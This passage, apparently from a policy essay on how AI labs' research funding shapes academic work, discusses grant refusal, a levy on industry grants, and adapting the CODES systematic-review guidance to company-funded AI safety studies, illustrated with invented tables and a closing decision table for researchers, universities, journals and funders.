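Refusal would also not, by itself, increase the amount of structural research. If all 100 researchers in the earlier example refused the lab's grants, the structural share of papers would rise from 31% back to 40%, but only because there would be 60 fewer papers a year on model-level measures. The number of structural papers would stay at 80. Refusal might stop structural researchers from losing university posts over the following generations, but expanding their work would require new funding.

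A tax on industry grants would raise some money for structural projects. Suppose a university receives ten technical grants of $500,000 and puts 10% of each into a fund the companies can't direct. That raises $500,000, enough for five legal projects at $100,000 each. Five of the university's 15 projects would then be structural, and each technical project would have $50,000 less. The tax would raise less if companies moved their grants to universities that didn't charge it. Funders may also resist. OpenAI's $5 million call caps indirect costs, the share a university takes for overheads, at 10%, which would leave little room for a tax on top of ordinary expenses.

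### Weighing funded studies in a review

Policymakers will read the company-funded studies that already exist, whatever universities decide. A systematic review collects and weighs all the studies on a question. Mark Petticrew and other health researchers wrote CODES because ordinary review methods can reproduce an industry's choice of questions. Half of the nutrition reviews published by Cochrane, a respected network of medical reviewers, covered only supplements, and 82% framed diet as a medical problem of missing nutrients. Even if the reviewers followed every rule, they had to work with studies funded mostly by food companies.

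Under the guidance, reviewers record each study's funding and its authors' affiliations and declared interests. They treat a missing declaration as unknown rather than as evidence of independence, and write to the authors about it. They also check whether industry money reached the study through a charity or institution. Then they compare results by funder. The next table shows these steps for an invented review of ways to reduce teenagers' dependence on chatbots.

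| Measure | Company-funded studies | Independent studies | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Break reminders | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Age limits | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company-funded studies find that break reminders cut daily use by an average of 20%, the independent studies find 5%, and the studies with unknown funding find 14%. Weighted equally, the 12 studies average 14%, which hides the large gap between the company-funded and independent results. The reviewer should look for other explanations before attributing the gap to funding. If the company-funded studies lasted a week and the independent ones lasted three months, the effect of the reminders may fade over time. Both sets of results could be correct, but a parent or regulator would care more about the three-month figure.

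The reviewer also checks whether the studies measured the right outcome. Alcohol companies' education programmes tend to report changes in knowledge and attitudes rather than in drinking. A lab could similarly report that teenagers liked a break reminder, or that it reduced their use, without measuring whether they became less dependent.

The empty liability row matters as much as the averages, because a review that ranked measures by the number of supporting studies would put liability last even though nobody had tested it. CODES gives the example of a review of drinking among sexual and gender minorities, funded by a charity that alcohol companies support. The review covered how common drinking was and which interventions helped, but not what drove it, a topic that would have included the industry's marketing to those groups. An AI reviewer should therefore list the measures that could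 address the harm before searching for studies, then report which ones nobody has tested.

A reviewer can also mislead readers by finding flaws in every study and concluding that there is "no good evidence". Industries have long demanded perfect evidence to delay regulation, and sometimes it can't be obtained, since researchers can't, for example, randomly assign liability laws to countries. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence is good enough for the decision at hand, and apply the same standard to measures labs favour and measures they dislike.

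CODES also advises reviewers not to let industry help set the review question, though companies may comment once the review is out. That advice needs some adjustment for AI, because lab employees may be the only people who know how a safeguard works. A reviewer can ask them factual questions and publish the answers without letting them decide what the review covers. The guidance came from informal agreement among experts, who did not test whether reviews that follow it reach more accurate conclusions.

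### A decision table

| Who decides | Go ahead if | Refuse or renegotiate if |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The question is worth studying without the company's money, and the contract lets the team publish without approval | The company saw results before it proposed the question, or can withdraw data the team needs |
| University | It publishes the grant's terms and has other money for topics the company won't fund | A department could not survive losing the grant |
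| Journal | Authors declare money, credits and access, and state who saw the data first | Nobody outside the company can check how it prepared the data |
| Funder | The call names structural questions, and people independent of the donors choose the winners | A donor can remove topics from the call or veto a grant |
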